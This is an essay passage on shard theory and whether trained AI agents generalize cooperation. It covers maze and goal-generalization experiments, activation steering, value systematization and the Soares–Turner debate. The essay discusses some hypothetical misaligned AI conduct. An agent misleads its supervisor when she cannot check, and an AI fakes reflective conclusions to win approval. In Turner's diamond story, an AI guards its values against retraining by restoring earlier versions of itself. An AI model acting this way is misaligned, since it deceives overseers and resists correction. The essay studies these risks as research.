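Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that when distinguishing levels are rare, training may accept a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If only 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the stand-in loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes. Whether training finds such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily.

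Their remedy is to use a second program that finds levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and trains the agent on those more often instead of drawing levels at a fixed rate. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps presenting it with such mazes. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried. When that score was instead estimated from the agent's past results, the method did worse in the chest game than ordinary random sampling.

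Developers could search in the same way for partners and stakes that make an agent stop cooperating. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct even in the rare levels, which is harder to arrange for cooperation. To separate concern for a partner from the pursuit of approval, training needs cases in which letting the partner down would win the grader's approval, but a grader who gives that approval will reward the wrong behavior.

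Udell is more hopeful about how much variety a learner gets without anyone arranging it. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, he argues that real-world tasks come mixed together in changing combinations. In his lollipop example, crude credit assignment strengthens useful and useless computations alike, but the next lollipop comes after a different mixture of computations. Random twitches gain no strength in the long run, because they lead to bad outcomes as often as good ones. Reliably useful computations keep gaining strength and come to respond to more kinds of input.

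Udell concludes that every proxy for reward that the learner can represent will have some lasting influence on the learner, as long as pursuing it brings a little extra reward. To give an agent a particular value, developers therefore need only ensure that the value contributes to reward during training, which he says "isn't that hard".

He argues that the agent acquires more values and that each value comes to apply more widely. The difference between these effects matters for cooperation because an agent could acquire fifty narrow habits of sharing, none of which covers a stranger. In the worked example, nine contexts produce both effects, since the agent ends up with nine weak habits tied to particular cues and one strong general tendency. But if a supervisor is present in every task, mixing the tasks does not teach the agent to respond to the dilemma rather than to the supervisor.

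The maze results also suggest that it takes more than "a little extra reward" to broaden what a network learns to seek. When the cheese could be on any of four squares during training, finding it took slightly more than going to the corner, but the network trained on those mazes still didn't seek cheese placed farther away. Networks trained with the cheese spread over wider regions fit Udell's account better. They sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, which counts against the rival view that an agent learns one stand-in at random and pursues only that.

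### Prominent cues and earlier lessons

How prominent a cue is depends on the network as well as the scene. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A person trained on the same task might have expected shape to matter more.

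In newer experiments, shape usually did matter more. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents kept one goal throughout training, while others switched from one goal to another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

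The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairings to give each object a single score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairings. Training had not required this consistency. A narrowly trained agent can thus have fairly stable preferences about things it has never seen, and a cooperative agent might likewise treat new partners consistently but not well.

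Crosses attracted the agents most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Redness predicted reward equally well in both cases, but it gained more weight when it was paired with a weaker feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model much like the worked example. Each feature has a salience, which sets how fast its value grows, and training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level. If an agent starts from zero and no feature resembles another, each feature's share of the learned value is its salience squared, divided by the sum of the squares for all the goal's features. Under the same rule, the cue that was three times as strong received nine-tenths of the 7. In their fitted model,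 the cross has a strength of 8.9 and red has a strength of 4.5, so about two-thirds of the value learned from a red cross attaches to the shape.

Earlier training also matters. Agents still valued the features of their first goal somewhat after training on a second, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have, because valuing the shared feature already led agents to the right object.

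The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose there is one context and a cue of ordinary strength, and the agent arrives with a weight of 3 on the cue from earlier training. Only 4 of the 7 is left to learn. The two features split it equally, so the general weight ends at 2 and the probability of cooperation without the cue is 0.27. If the agent instead arrives with a weight of 3 on the dilemma feature, the same cooperative training brings the general weight to 5 and the probability to 0.88.

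If developers first train an agent to obey a supervisor, rewarding it for cooperating under supervision may therefore add little to its concern for partners. An agent that already tends to act on other people's needs has an advantage in developing that concern. Whether language models, which have learned social concepts from text, adopt the narrow or the general solution is a separate question.

Brown and Young's model predicted an agent's choices from its training history. The version that used the whole history was right about the direction in 88 per cent of clear-cut pairings, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used every stage but not their order reached 87 per cent, so order made little difference on average, although it could change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature.

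The researchers used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits coloured shapes, but a social dilemma depends on how several parties' possible gains relate to each other, and a network may have no single feature for that relation that could compete with a cue.

### An agent that learned two goals

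Training often ends between the extremes, leaving an agent with both a general tendency and a narrow one. Mini and colleagues examined the internals of such an agent, a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five area. Turner, who supervised the study, reported finding evidence for situational shards in this network.

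The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that area and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The network was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

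The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. So the network was most likely to pursue cheese near where cheese had been in training, as shard theory would predict.

Mini and colleagues also pointed to the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that cared only about reaching cheese quickly would count steps and ignore this distance, so they took the effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit. The evidence for this is weaker. Dropping straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in four of the thirteen networks with reported figures, its effect was zero or slightly reversed.

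They then looked for the parts of the network responsible for cheese-seeking. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity marked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the point where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11 per cent.

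They could also steer the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the farther the spot was from the route to the corner, and they couldn't get the mouse to visit some places at all. Changing all 11 channels helped a little. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than either method, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits that they had not found.

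In a further test, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", from the network's activity as it ran, the network largely ignored the cheese. Adding a similar "corner vector" drew it more strongly toward the corner, and the two changes did not interfere with each other when combined. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had little effect.

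These results support shard theory's claim that one reward can leave an agent with several tendencies whose influence depends on the situation. They give less support to its idea that shards are separate parts that compete with each other. The 11 channels carry information about where the cheese is, which any cheese-seeking network would need. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction may have kept the network from detecting the cheese without removing anything like a desire for it. A single rule that weighed closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner could also produce the same pattern of choices as two competing shards.

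*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), a smaller study, examined whether an agent that pursues many goals has a general mechanism that can serve any of them. A researcher trained a network of 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft that rewards gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher first tried to read the agent's current goal from the network's internal activity. These readings were accurate, but no more accurate than predictions made from the screen alone, and adding the patterns matching a goal to the network's activity didn't change what the agent pursued.

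Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as killing cows, with a heavy penalty for changing the weights. Transplanting only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights into the original agent made it as good at the new task as the fully retrained copy. When the agent received two sets of transplanted weights at once, it mostly pursued both goals.

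The researcher tentatively concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to specific goals, like shards that activate under certain conditions, and no general planner that someone could aim at a goal of their choosing. The researcher considers the evidence on goal-related weights inconclusive. The penalty on altering weights favours small changes, and a small change can redirect an agent without corresponding to a part that was already there. If cooperation took the form of such reflexes, an agent might need separate training for each kind of joint task. Training would probably still carry over somewhat between similar tasks, since the weights that changed most for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons.

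## How separate cooperative tendencies could combine

Suppose an AI system works for a company and has learned to cooperate in three ways. It shares credit with its teammates, reports honestly to its supervisor, and keeps its agreements with a supplier it trades with every week. Developers rewarded each habit in its own setting, so according to shard theory, the system has at least three cooperation shards.

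Either of two simple rules would produce all three habits. The concern rule is to give weight to what others want, since the teammates want recognition, the supervisor wants accurate reports and the supplier wants its money. The goodwill rule is to keep the goodwill of anyone who can return a favor or retaliate, as all of these people can.

The two rules differ over a stranger who can do neither. For example, the system might find a backup of files that a woman at another company has lost. Sending it to her would take a few minutes. She would never learn who sent it, and nobody at the system's own company would know whether it had been sent. The concern rule would lead the system to send the backup, but the goodwill rule would not. Merging the three habits into a single rule would therefore make the system more consistent, but not necessarily more cooperative.

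### Shards that go on bidding case by case

The shards may not merge. Each would then stay as training left it and influence a decision when something activates it. The system would keep treating its teammates, supervisor and supplier well. The stranger would activate none of the three shards strongly, so whether she gets her files would depend on whatever else is influencing the system at the time, such as a habit of finishing the current task quickly.

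This kind of cooperation can still be fairly subtle. On the AXRP podcast, Pope gave the example of a shard that responds to rude thoughts and pushes a person's thinking away from rudeness. Such a shard might well affect how someone treats a stranger. He also thinks different kinds of thinking activate different groups of shards. Choosing from a menu activates quick shards closely tied to the senses, while philosophical reflection activates more abstract ones. A system built like this could be considerate when planning its week but careless when in a hurry.

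The habits will sometimes conflict. If a teammate asks for credit for work she didn't do, the credit-sharing shard favours agreeing and the honest-reporting shard opposes it. The outcome may depend on whether the system is reading her message or filling in the supervisor's form. Turner illustrates the harm from such conflicts with an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs while it works, it ends up with fewer of both. A better-organized agent would get more of everything its shards favour, so he expects shards to become better organized if they have the time and ability to change themselves.

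Pope cites some evidence that trained networks remain loosely organized. When researchers swap two neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model, the model usually still works fairly well, as if it were combining many partly independent pathways. But this evidence concerns how networks compute and doesn't show how many goals they have, because a network with one goal could be organized this way as easily as a network with many.

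### The missing middle

Before shards can bargain with each other or take control, some of them must be able to predict consequences and act on those predictions. Critics object that shard theory doesn't explain where such shards come from. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noted that its founders compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. He thought they were so keen to reject the idea of a perfectly rational agent that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

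Another critic pointed out that the theory starts with reflexes such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with competing agents that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. Everyone had already assumed that an AI system would begin as a set of rules of thumb and end as a rational agent, but nobody knew how that change happened. The critic thought shard theory left the same change unexplained for the smaller agents inside the system.

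Turner replied by extending the juice story. A baby already has a reflex to grab juice in front of him. One day he happens to turn around when he knows there is juice behind him. He sees the juice and drinks it, and the reward makes him more likely to turn around whenever his world model places juice behind him. After many such episodes, he has learned to plan crudely, making a movement because he expects it to bring juice into view. He needs to learn little else to do this, because he has already learned to predict what his movements will do. Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained.

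The account explains how a reflex could become a short plan, but not how a shard could come to anticipate another shard and bargain with it. To explain this, Ngo suggests a hierarchy in which simple rules of thumb combine into larger, more goal-directed units at each level, an old idea that he finds in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*.

How the three habits combine depends a lot on which tendencies learn to plan first. A tendency that is active in every task, such as getting the task finished, has more chances to be rewarded for planning ahead than one that is active only in the weekly trade. If it starts planning while credit-sharing is still a reflex, the two can't have equal influence on how they combine. Shard theory doesn't predict which tendencies will learn to plan first.

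### Bargaining toward a common policy

Udell suggests in *Shard Theory* that if several shards become capable planners, we model them as negotiators with some shared and some opposed interests. They can affect each other only through their connections in the network, the actions of the agent they share, and continued training as the agent learns to predict its surroundings. They might still settle on one policy that each shard follows when active. He compares this to how people test a moral philosophy against their intuitions about particular cases.

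A compromise could resolve the conflict between the two shards over the teammate who wants undeserved credit. The system could be generous about everything she did and accurate about what she didn't do, and so do most of what each shard steers it toward.

The stranger's case is harder to explain, because the common policy only has to satisfy the shards in their own contexts. The concern rule and the goodwill rule both do that, but so would three separate rules that don't cover strangers. Leaving the woman without her files would not conflict with any shard. If the system settles on the concern rule, something other than the bargain must explain why.

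One such influence could be the concepts the shards share. Udell notes that shards may share feature detectors, the parts of a network that recognise things, or have their own. If the credit-sharing and trading shards both rely on one detector for what another person wants, the system can easily arrive at the concern rule. But if one shard responds to a teammate's name and the other to a payment date, the system must first learn what the two situations have in common.

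Udell hopes that if developers can give an AI system some shards for human values, these will act as "our representatives on the inside" and bargain for what people care about as the system gets smarter. Even a small share of influence could then matter a great deal. In the example, the teammates, the supervisor and the supplier each have a shard that represents them, but the stranger has one only if some shard already applies to people like her.

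The bargaining may also stop well short of full agreement. Pope once thought that shards would make every trade that benefited them, including something like insurance contracts against future contexts. By 2023 he thought this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict which contexts it will face and weight its shards accordingly, and the number of possible inputs is probably exponentially large. An agent that expects to spend the year with its teammates but then moves to a trading desk will have bargained with the wrong weights. Pope therefore thinks of human values as negotiated coalitions rather than a single final objective.

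When shards bargain poorly, old reflexes can take over. Udell gives the example of a person who alternates between carefully avoiding the bar and binge drinking. Most of the person's shards keep the drinking shard inactive by steering him away from anything to do with alcohol, but a strong enough cue activates it and he drinks. The system might likewise have a policy of honest reporting that fails when an especially friendly teammate asks for a favour.

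### One shard gaining control

If only one shard can plan, it has little need to bargain. Udell expects agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically across many contexts, to "route around" smaller shards whose aims conflict with theirs. Pope and Filan discussed the example of someone who keeps Oreos out of sight to stay healthy. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that would otherwise stay inactive. An agent that put fixed values on fitness and Oreos would gain nothing by hiding them, since it could weigh one against the other.

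Avoiding a shard's triggers can also permanently reduce its influence. Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard produces a single number, its logit. The agent follows a shard with a probability equal to e raised to that shard's logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the shards (the softmax formula). Two shards with equal logits each determine the agent's action half the time. If one logit rises by 3 and the other stays the same, the first shard's share becomes e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent.

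The second shard's share drops, even though its logit hasn't fallen, because the agent no longer enters situations where reward could strengthen it, while the other shard stays active and keeps gaining strength. The table also shows the planning shard's share when all three cooperative shards, each with a logit of 0, oppose it.

| Planning shard's gain | Its share against one shard | Its share against three |
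|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

The three habits together last longer against the planning shard than one does, but it still outweighs them eventually if it keeps gaining strength. In practice, its gains could stop at 1, because a policy gradient adds almost nothing once the agent fully expects its reward. The model also treats every shard as active in every decision, although shard theory's main claim is that they aren't. However, Chan notes that methods developers use to keep networks simple could speed up the process by removing circuits that are no longer used. He is unsure whether agents become more coherent because one shard takes control or because shards merge and reconcile.

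The effect on cooperation depends on which shard does the planning. If the shard for finishing tasks quickly controls it, the system may choose solo assignments because teammates slow it down. Credit-sharing then gets no further reward and could fall from half of the decisions to a twentieth, even though nobody punished it.

A planning shard can also protect cooperation. Udell describes a person who turns down a place at a prestigious law school. The money would have helped with his other goals, but he expects that the school would reward an egoistic streak he dislikes in himself until it took over. A system with a cooperative planning shard might similarly refuse assignments that reward it for cheating suppliers. This would protect its existing habits, but the stranger would benefit only if the shard's goal were broad enough to include her.

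### Systematizing values into simpler ones

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes a process that could change the habits themselves. An agent systematizes its values when it starts representing them as special cases of simpler, broader values, as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and requires giving up others.

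Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Training could favour both. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often add penalties that strengthen this tendency. Each training step also changes a network only slightly, which by default helps to preserve what it has already learned.

Two of Ngo's examples closely resemble the concern rule and the goodwill rule. A system that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematize these into "benevolence towards other agents". A system that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might end up valuing "gaining influence over humans".

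It isn't obvious which of the two would be simpler. Pope argued on the podcast that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes. Always being honest is such a function, whereas being honest only when a lie would be noticed requires tracking small clues about the listener. This favours the concern rule, which doesn't require the system to judge who can repay it. Filan answered that doing whatever people rate highly could equally be the simple option, and that the added complexity would come from tracking where their ratings differ from what they really want. Pope agreed that training pushes a system toward highly rated behaviour.

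Ngo holds that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. A system that regularly predicts who will reward or penalize it therefore already has most of what it needs for the goodwill rule. It may also understand what other people want without acting on it. Pope describes language models that internally represent whether one sentence implies another. When researchers trained such models further to judge implication, some learned to rely on how many words the two sentences shared. These models made no mistakes on the training data but failed on other kinds of sentences.

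Systematization can also weaken the original habits. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He says that, in shard theory's terms, negotiations between shards may produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. He is therefore sceptical of arguments that appeal to shards to show that the risk from AI is very low. If the system adopted the goodwill rule, it could mislead its supervisor whenever she had no way to check. Even the concern rule, while making the system kinder to strangers, might lead it to tell her a comforting falsehood.

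All of this could happen after training. Ngo thinks an unfamiliar situation might trigger systematization, much as a politician might promise to govern well but think seriously about how to use power only after winning. The system might have no settled view about people who can't repay it until it encounters the woman with the lost files.

A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why an agent would replace several values with one rule. If the agent cares about shared credit, honest reports and kept bargains for their own sake, discovering one rule behind them gives it no reason to care about the rule instead. It might use the rule as a shortcut while still checking its plans against the three original values. Ngo replied that the original values are poorly defined, since they don't settle what counts as lying or what to do when two of them conflict, and that a capable agent will tend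 to correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

The commenter then imagined an agent that has a perfect model of the world and loves two people, Alice and Bob. It might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, but its love for them would still determine what it did. The commenter thought people confuse means with ends because learning keeps changing their values. Ngo agreed that this was probably part of the explanation, but thought that for people, who lack a perfect model, the main reason was that systematizing makes their values better defined.

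Ngo's reply offers a reason for an agent to settle conflicts between its values, but the agent could do that without adopting a simpler value. As another commenter suggested, it could add an exception, so that honesty takes priority over generosity in a particular kind of situation. Expert chess players develop this way, as their rules become more specific and gain many exceptions. A system that did the same would get better at dealing with teammates, supervisors and suppliers without becoming better prepared to deal with strangers.

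Ngo also describes the reverse process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. A system that values resources in general may come to value only money if its later training involves no other resource. People who care about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about particular friends. A generally cooperative system that worked with only one team might narrow its concern to that team.

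The two processes can work together. Ngo points out that if an agent systematizes all its values but one, the leftover value looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it would make the agent much simpler. If developers had also taught the system to help strangers, that habit would be the leftover, because the goodwill rule would cover only the other three.

### Whether shards would merge into one utility function

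A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average. Udell regards shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to represent a whole one, with each shard contributing a term. If the shards negotiated perfectly, together they would act much like an agent maximizing a blend of those terms.

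Turner agrees that many kinds of shard-based agent would end up maximizing expected utility, but considers this a fairly mild claim. In his view, the agent adopts a utility function as a standard for making decisions, and its shards would reject any function they could foresee leading to absurd results. In December 2022 he added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, his 2022 thought experiment about training an AI to value diamonds. He wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimizing a single familiar quantity, such as diamonds, seems "extremely hard and anti-natural".

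A critic asked Turner why the shards wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function that fully represented them all. This would prevent conflicts even in situations nobody had foreseen, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. The critic also doubted that the result would be safe. Shards that aren't very smart might choose a bad function, or one that suits the system but not people. Competition might also push AI systems to become optimizers before they were ready.

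Pope is more doubtful that a utility function is the right description. Almost anything, including a rock, can count as maximizing some function. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimizes an "energy function" and gives exactly the same outputs, but preferences are no easier to read from that function than from the network's weights. Pope also thinks an accurate utility function for a person would be extremely complicated and nothing like "maximize money".

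The important difference for the stranger is that a utility function must assign a number both to sending the backup and to ignoring it. But a blend of the three original terms counts only shared credit, honest reports and kept bargains, so unless one of those terms is broader than it looks, her loss adds nothing and only the few minutes' work affects the choice. Turner adds that an agent wouldn't spend much computation on situations it doesn't expect to meet. If he is right, the system may not work out how much she counts until it has found her files.

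### Whether combining is to blame

Critics worried that an agent's values would change disastrously as it became more reflective. Turner replied that an agent that values diamonds has a straightforward reason to prevent such a change, because it would lead to fewer diamonds. He considered this argument fairly strong but wanted more serious work on the question, such as a mathematical theory of value coalitions. By the same argument, a system that values honest reports should resist any merger of its values that would lead to fewer honest reports. But it would have no such reason to resist a merger that ignores the stranger, because that merger wouldn't reduce anything the system already values.

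Charlie Steiner argues in *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023) that the trouble starts earlier, with the choice of training cases. By magic he means steps nobody yet knows how to carry out. Developers who want a considerate system must decide whether to reward it for helping individuals or groups, which ones, and over what period. They must also decide whether to include many ethical dilemmas or only a few, and each choice would produce different shards. For example, if the three habits never conflicted in training, the system would have no practice in settling such conflicts.

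A supporter of shard theory replied that almost any set of human-friendly values would be good enough, and was more worried that desirable shards might interact badly and push the agent toward bizarre and harmful behaviour. Steiner asked why anyone should expect each shard to generalize well on its own if shards can generalize badly once they have condensed into something simpler.

In the example, each habit is ambiguous even before the habits combine. The system may share credit with teammates because they want recognition or because they can return the favour, and the same two kinds of reason may explain its honest reports and kept bargains. Developers could test the habits one at a time by checking whether the system credits a teammate who is leaving for good, reports honestly when the supervisor seems unable to check, and pays a supplier that is about to close. If it fails these tests,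 the separate habits already depended on the goodwill rule.

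## Whether reflection extends cooperation or removes it

Suppose an AI system readily helps people, but only when it can see them, and then notices this pattern while examining its own conduct. It might decide that people out of sight deserve help too, or that helping the people it can see was just a quirk. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, describes such a system in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). The AI discovers that its niceness "binds only when there's actually a smiling human" in view, and resolves the inconsistency by discarding niceness instead of generalizing it.

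The AI in this example starts with a sincere but context-bound habit, which is what shard theory would lead us to expect from training. It loses the habit by reflecting, that is, by examining and revising its own values and decision rules. Soares admits that his specific examples are implausible, but he uses them to support the more general claim that small differences in how an agent reflects can lead to large differences in what it does afterwards.

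### Soares's argument

Soares is responding to a hopeful view that he attributes partly to shard theorists. On this view, an AI that develops among other agents, and is rewarded for cooperating with them and penalized for wronging them, might adopt kindness as a core goal, as people do. Supporters argue that real concern for others seems to be an advantage, because people are good at spotting those who make deals without caring about the other side, and sociopaths have not replaced everyone else.

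Soares thinks niceness spread because it helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. But he argues that an agent can also win allies without being nice, by building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging with them. Shard theorists can answer that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, whereas developers choose what to reward and can reward an AI for helping someone who will never return the favour. This answer works only if training includes cases where a nice agent and one guarding its reputation would act differently.

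Human niceness also depends on many details, such as how far we adopt other people's goals, how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating we notice. Soares thinks a very different mind would probably differ in these details, and that people might not recognise the result as niceness. Power corrupts people, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

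Turner objected to calling niceness "unnatural". If shard theory is correct, niceness occurs in nature as a predictable result of how people form values, so he would call it "contingent". Soares also uses "contingent" when he discusses the details, so they disagree mainly about how rare the right conditions are. If niceness is contingent, developers can at least look for conditions that produce it, though Turner's correction doesn't identify them.

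Soares also argues that different minds will turn means into ends in different ways. People may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might represent itself and people in separate formats and never develop empathy, even if it received the same rewards a child does. Choosing the rewards doesn't answer this objection, because Soares's point is that the same rewards can affect two learners differently.

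Soares's last premise is about reflection. An AI might be nice when it thinks about particular people but recommend harsh measures when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might then decide that the game theory is right and replace its niceness with other tools that do the same job. Soares compares this to a person who loves sneering at a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After enough thought, the person may side with the unease, even though the pleasure was much stronger.

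In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), Soares adds that people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one after another, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might come to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. One reader replied that human morality is inconsistent because nothing ever trained people to care about others as such, and that at most they learned to look trustworthy to likely partners. If developers reward care directly, an AI may have fewer inconsistencies to resolve, but we still wouldn't know how it would resolve the rest.

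### Which values have a say

Turner's main answer, which he also gave about diamonds, is that an agent judges any proposed change by the values it already has. An AI that cares about people should therefore refuse to discard its niceness, because discarding it would leave people without help.

This protects niceness only if niceness is active when the AI considers the change. Turner accepts a similar condition in his reply to Soares, where he writes that strong influence on decisions in one context doesn't guarantee that a shard will survive. The shard seemingly also has to be active broadly and during reflection. Soares's AI may well review its conduct when no human is in view, and its niceness is inactive then.

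An invented example shows how much could depend on how strongly the thought of absent people activates the niceness shard. Suppose the AI is choosing between helping everyone, including people it can't see, and helping no one. A shard for finishing tasks favours giving up helping with a strength of 1. The niceness shard favours helping with a strength of 3 when fully active, so until now the AI has helped everyone it could see. If the thought of absent people activates the niceness shard at 0.4 of full strength, it contributes 1.2 and the AI extends its help to everyone. At 0.3 it contributes only 0.9, and the AI stops helping even the people in front of it. Before this choice, both AIs would have behaved the same way around smiling humans, so nobody could have told them apart by watching them there.

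The AI could also leave the habit alone. Caring only about people in view isn't contradictory, and an agent that doesn't mind having patchy values has nothing to resolve. Soares, however, assumes that a capable agent will look for conflicts and inefficiencies in itself and remove them.

Turner thinks the person in the sneering example gives up sneering because it conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, which are more active during reflection. He sees this as one understandable way for a shard to disappear, not as evidence that any value might vanish for obscure reasons. Shards that compete only for resources could trade instead. For example, a shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples could each take the comets that suit it best. Cooperation and finishing tasks compete mainly for time, so they might reach a similar settlement if both take part.

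Another commenter on *Contra shard theory* expected reflection to preserve mainly the shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as shards for doing science or seeking power. The rest would be like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people regard as a moral principle. An AI might similarly plan around its habit of helping whoever is in front of it without endorsing that habit.

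One proposed remedy treats self-reflection as another training context. Developers would have the AI examine its values during training and reward it for reaching the intended conclusion, such as that people it can't see also matter. The proposal follows naturally from shard theory, but an AI that wanted approval would learn to state the same conclusion. Developers would therefore need to start before the AI could fake its answers, and check afterward whether it treated unseen people any better.

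Readers also argued about whether people keep wanting children as they gain intelligence and power. One noted that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, as contraception and consumer goods make it easier to satisfy other desires. Another answered that many people still have children and seem to value them for their own sake. Education and income affect many things besides how people reflect, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that a value can shrink without disappearing.

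### Turner's diamond story

Turner's fullest account of how a shard could survive reflection is his 2022 thought experiment about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. Before the AI in his story receives any reward, it learns about the world by predicting data and imitating people, including some who walk toward diamonds because they want them, so it already has the concept of a diamond when the rewards begin.

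Developers reward this AI for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. They do this early, while the AI knows too little about its training to game it. They then set harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, that each end beside a diamond. The AI learns to plan, and every success strengthens the diamond shard. The developers also offer gambles, rewarding the AI when it chooses a 50% chance of five diamonds (2.5 on average) over a guaranteed two.

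Over time the AI learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares the AI to a person who wants pretzels only when he is near them. To predict whether he will eat any before leaving home, he has to know that passing the bag will make him want some. Once the AI understands how further training could change it, it protects its interest in diamonds by testing changes on copies of itself and restoring an earlier version if its values drift.

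Finally, the shards agree on a consistent policy. Without one, the AI might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to collect a hundred others, even though it could have looked at the nearby one later. Turner calls this agreement a "values handshake" and expects the AI to keep making many diamonds, among other things.

Soares doubted nearly every stage of this. He argued that training centred on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that tasks demanding real thought would reward other goals, such as understanding the world. He also expected the AI to value stand-ins, such as things that glitter or being near diamonds. And he saw no argument that reflection would leave it maximizing diamonds, as his institute's original problem required.

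Turner replied that his training plan already included demanding tasks, and he agreed that other shards would form. He asked why the stand-ins should replace an interest in diamonds instead of existing alongside it. He did consider a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways the plan could fail, and he had never claimed to produce a pure diamond maximizer.

A partner needs an AI only to give cooperation enough weight among its other goals, so Soares's demand for an AI that optimizes exactly one thing doesn't apply to cooperation. The objection about rival goals does apply, since many demanding tasks involve no partner. The objection about stand-ins also applies, and it is harder to answer for cooperation, because developers can easily replace the diamond with a sapphire but can't so easily separate approval from cooperation.

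The objection about reflection is the most serious for cooperation. Turner's diamond shard becomes active in most situations because every task ends beside a diamond, and few developers could put a partner in every task. His story includes a weak shard for human approval, which is active mainly near humans in the original training setting. It doesn't stop the AI from killing everyone, an outcome Turner allows because only diamonds count in the exercise. So even if the story is right about how a strong, broad value could survive, it gives little reason to expect that a weak social one would.

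Turner also leaves open what happens when an AI's picture of itself changes. If it believes it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on a server farm, what counts as being near a diamond may become unclear. A value tied to a human in front of a camera would have the same problem.

### Language models that reason before choosing

We can't yet watch an AI system revise its values in the way Soares describes, but researchers have tested whether language models cooperate less when they reason first. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them all to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, but each other player gains 50.

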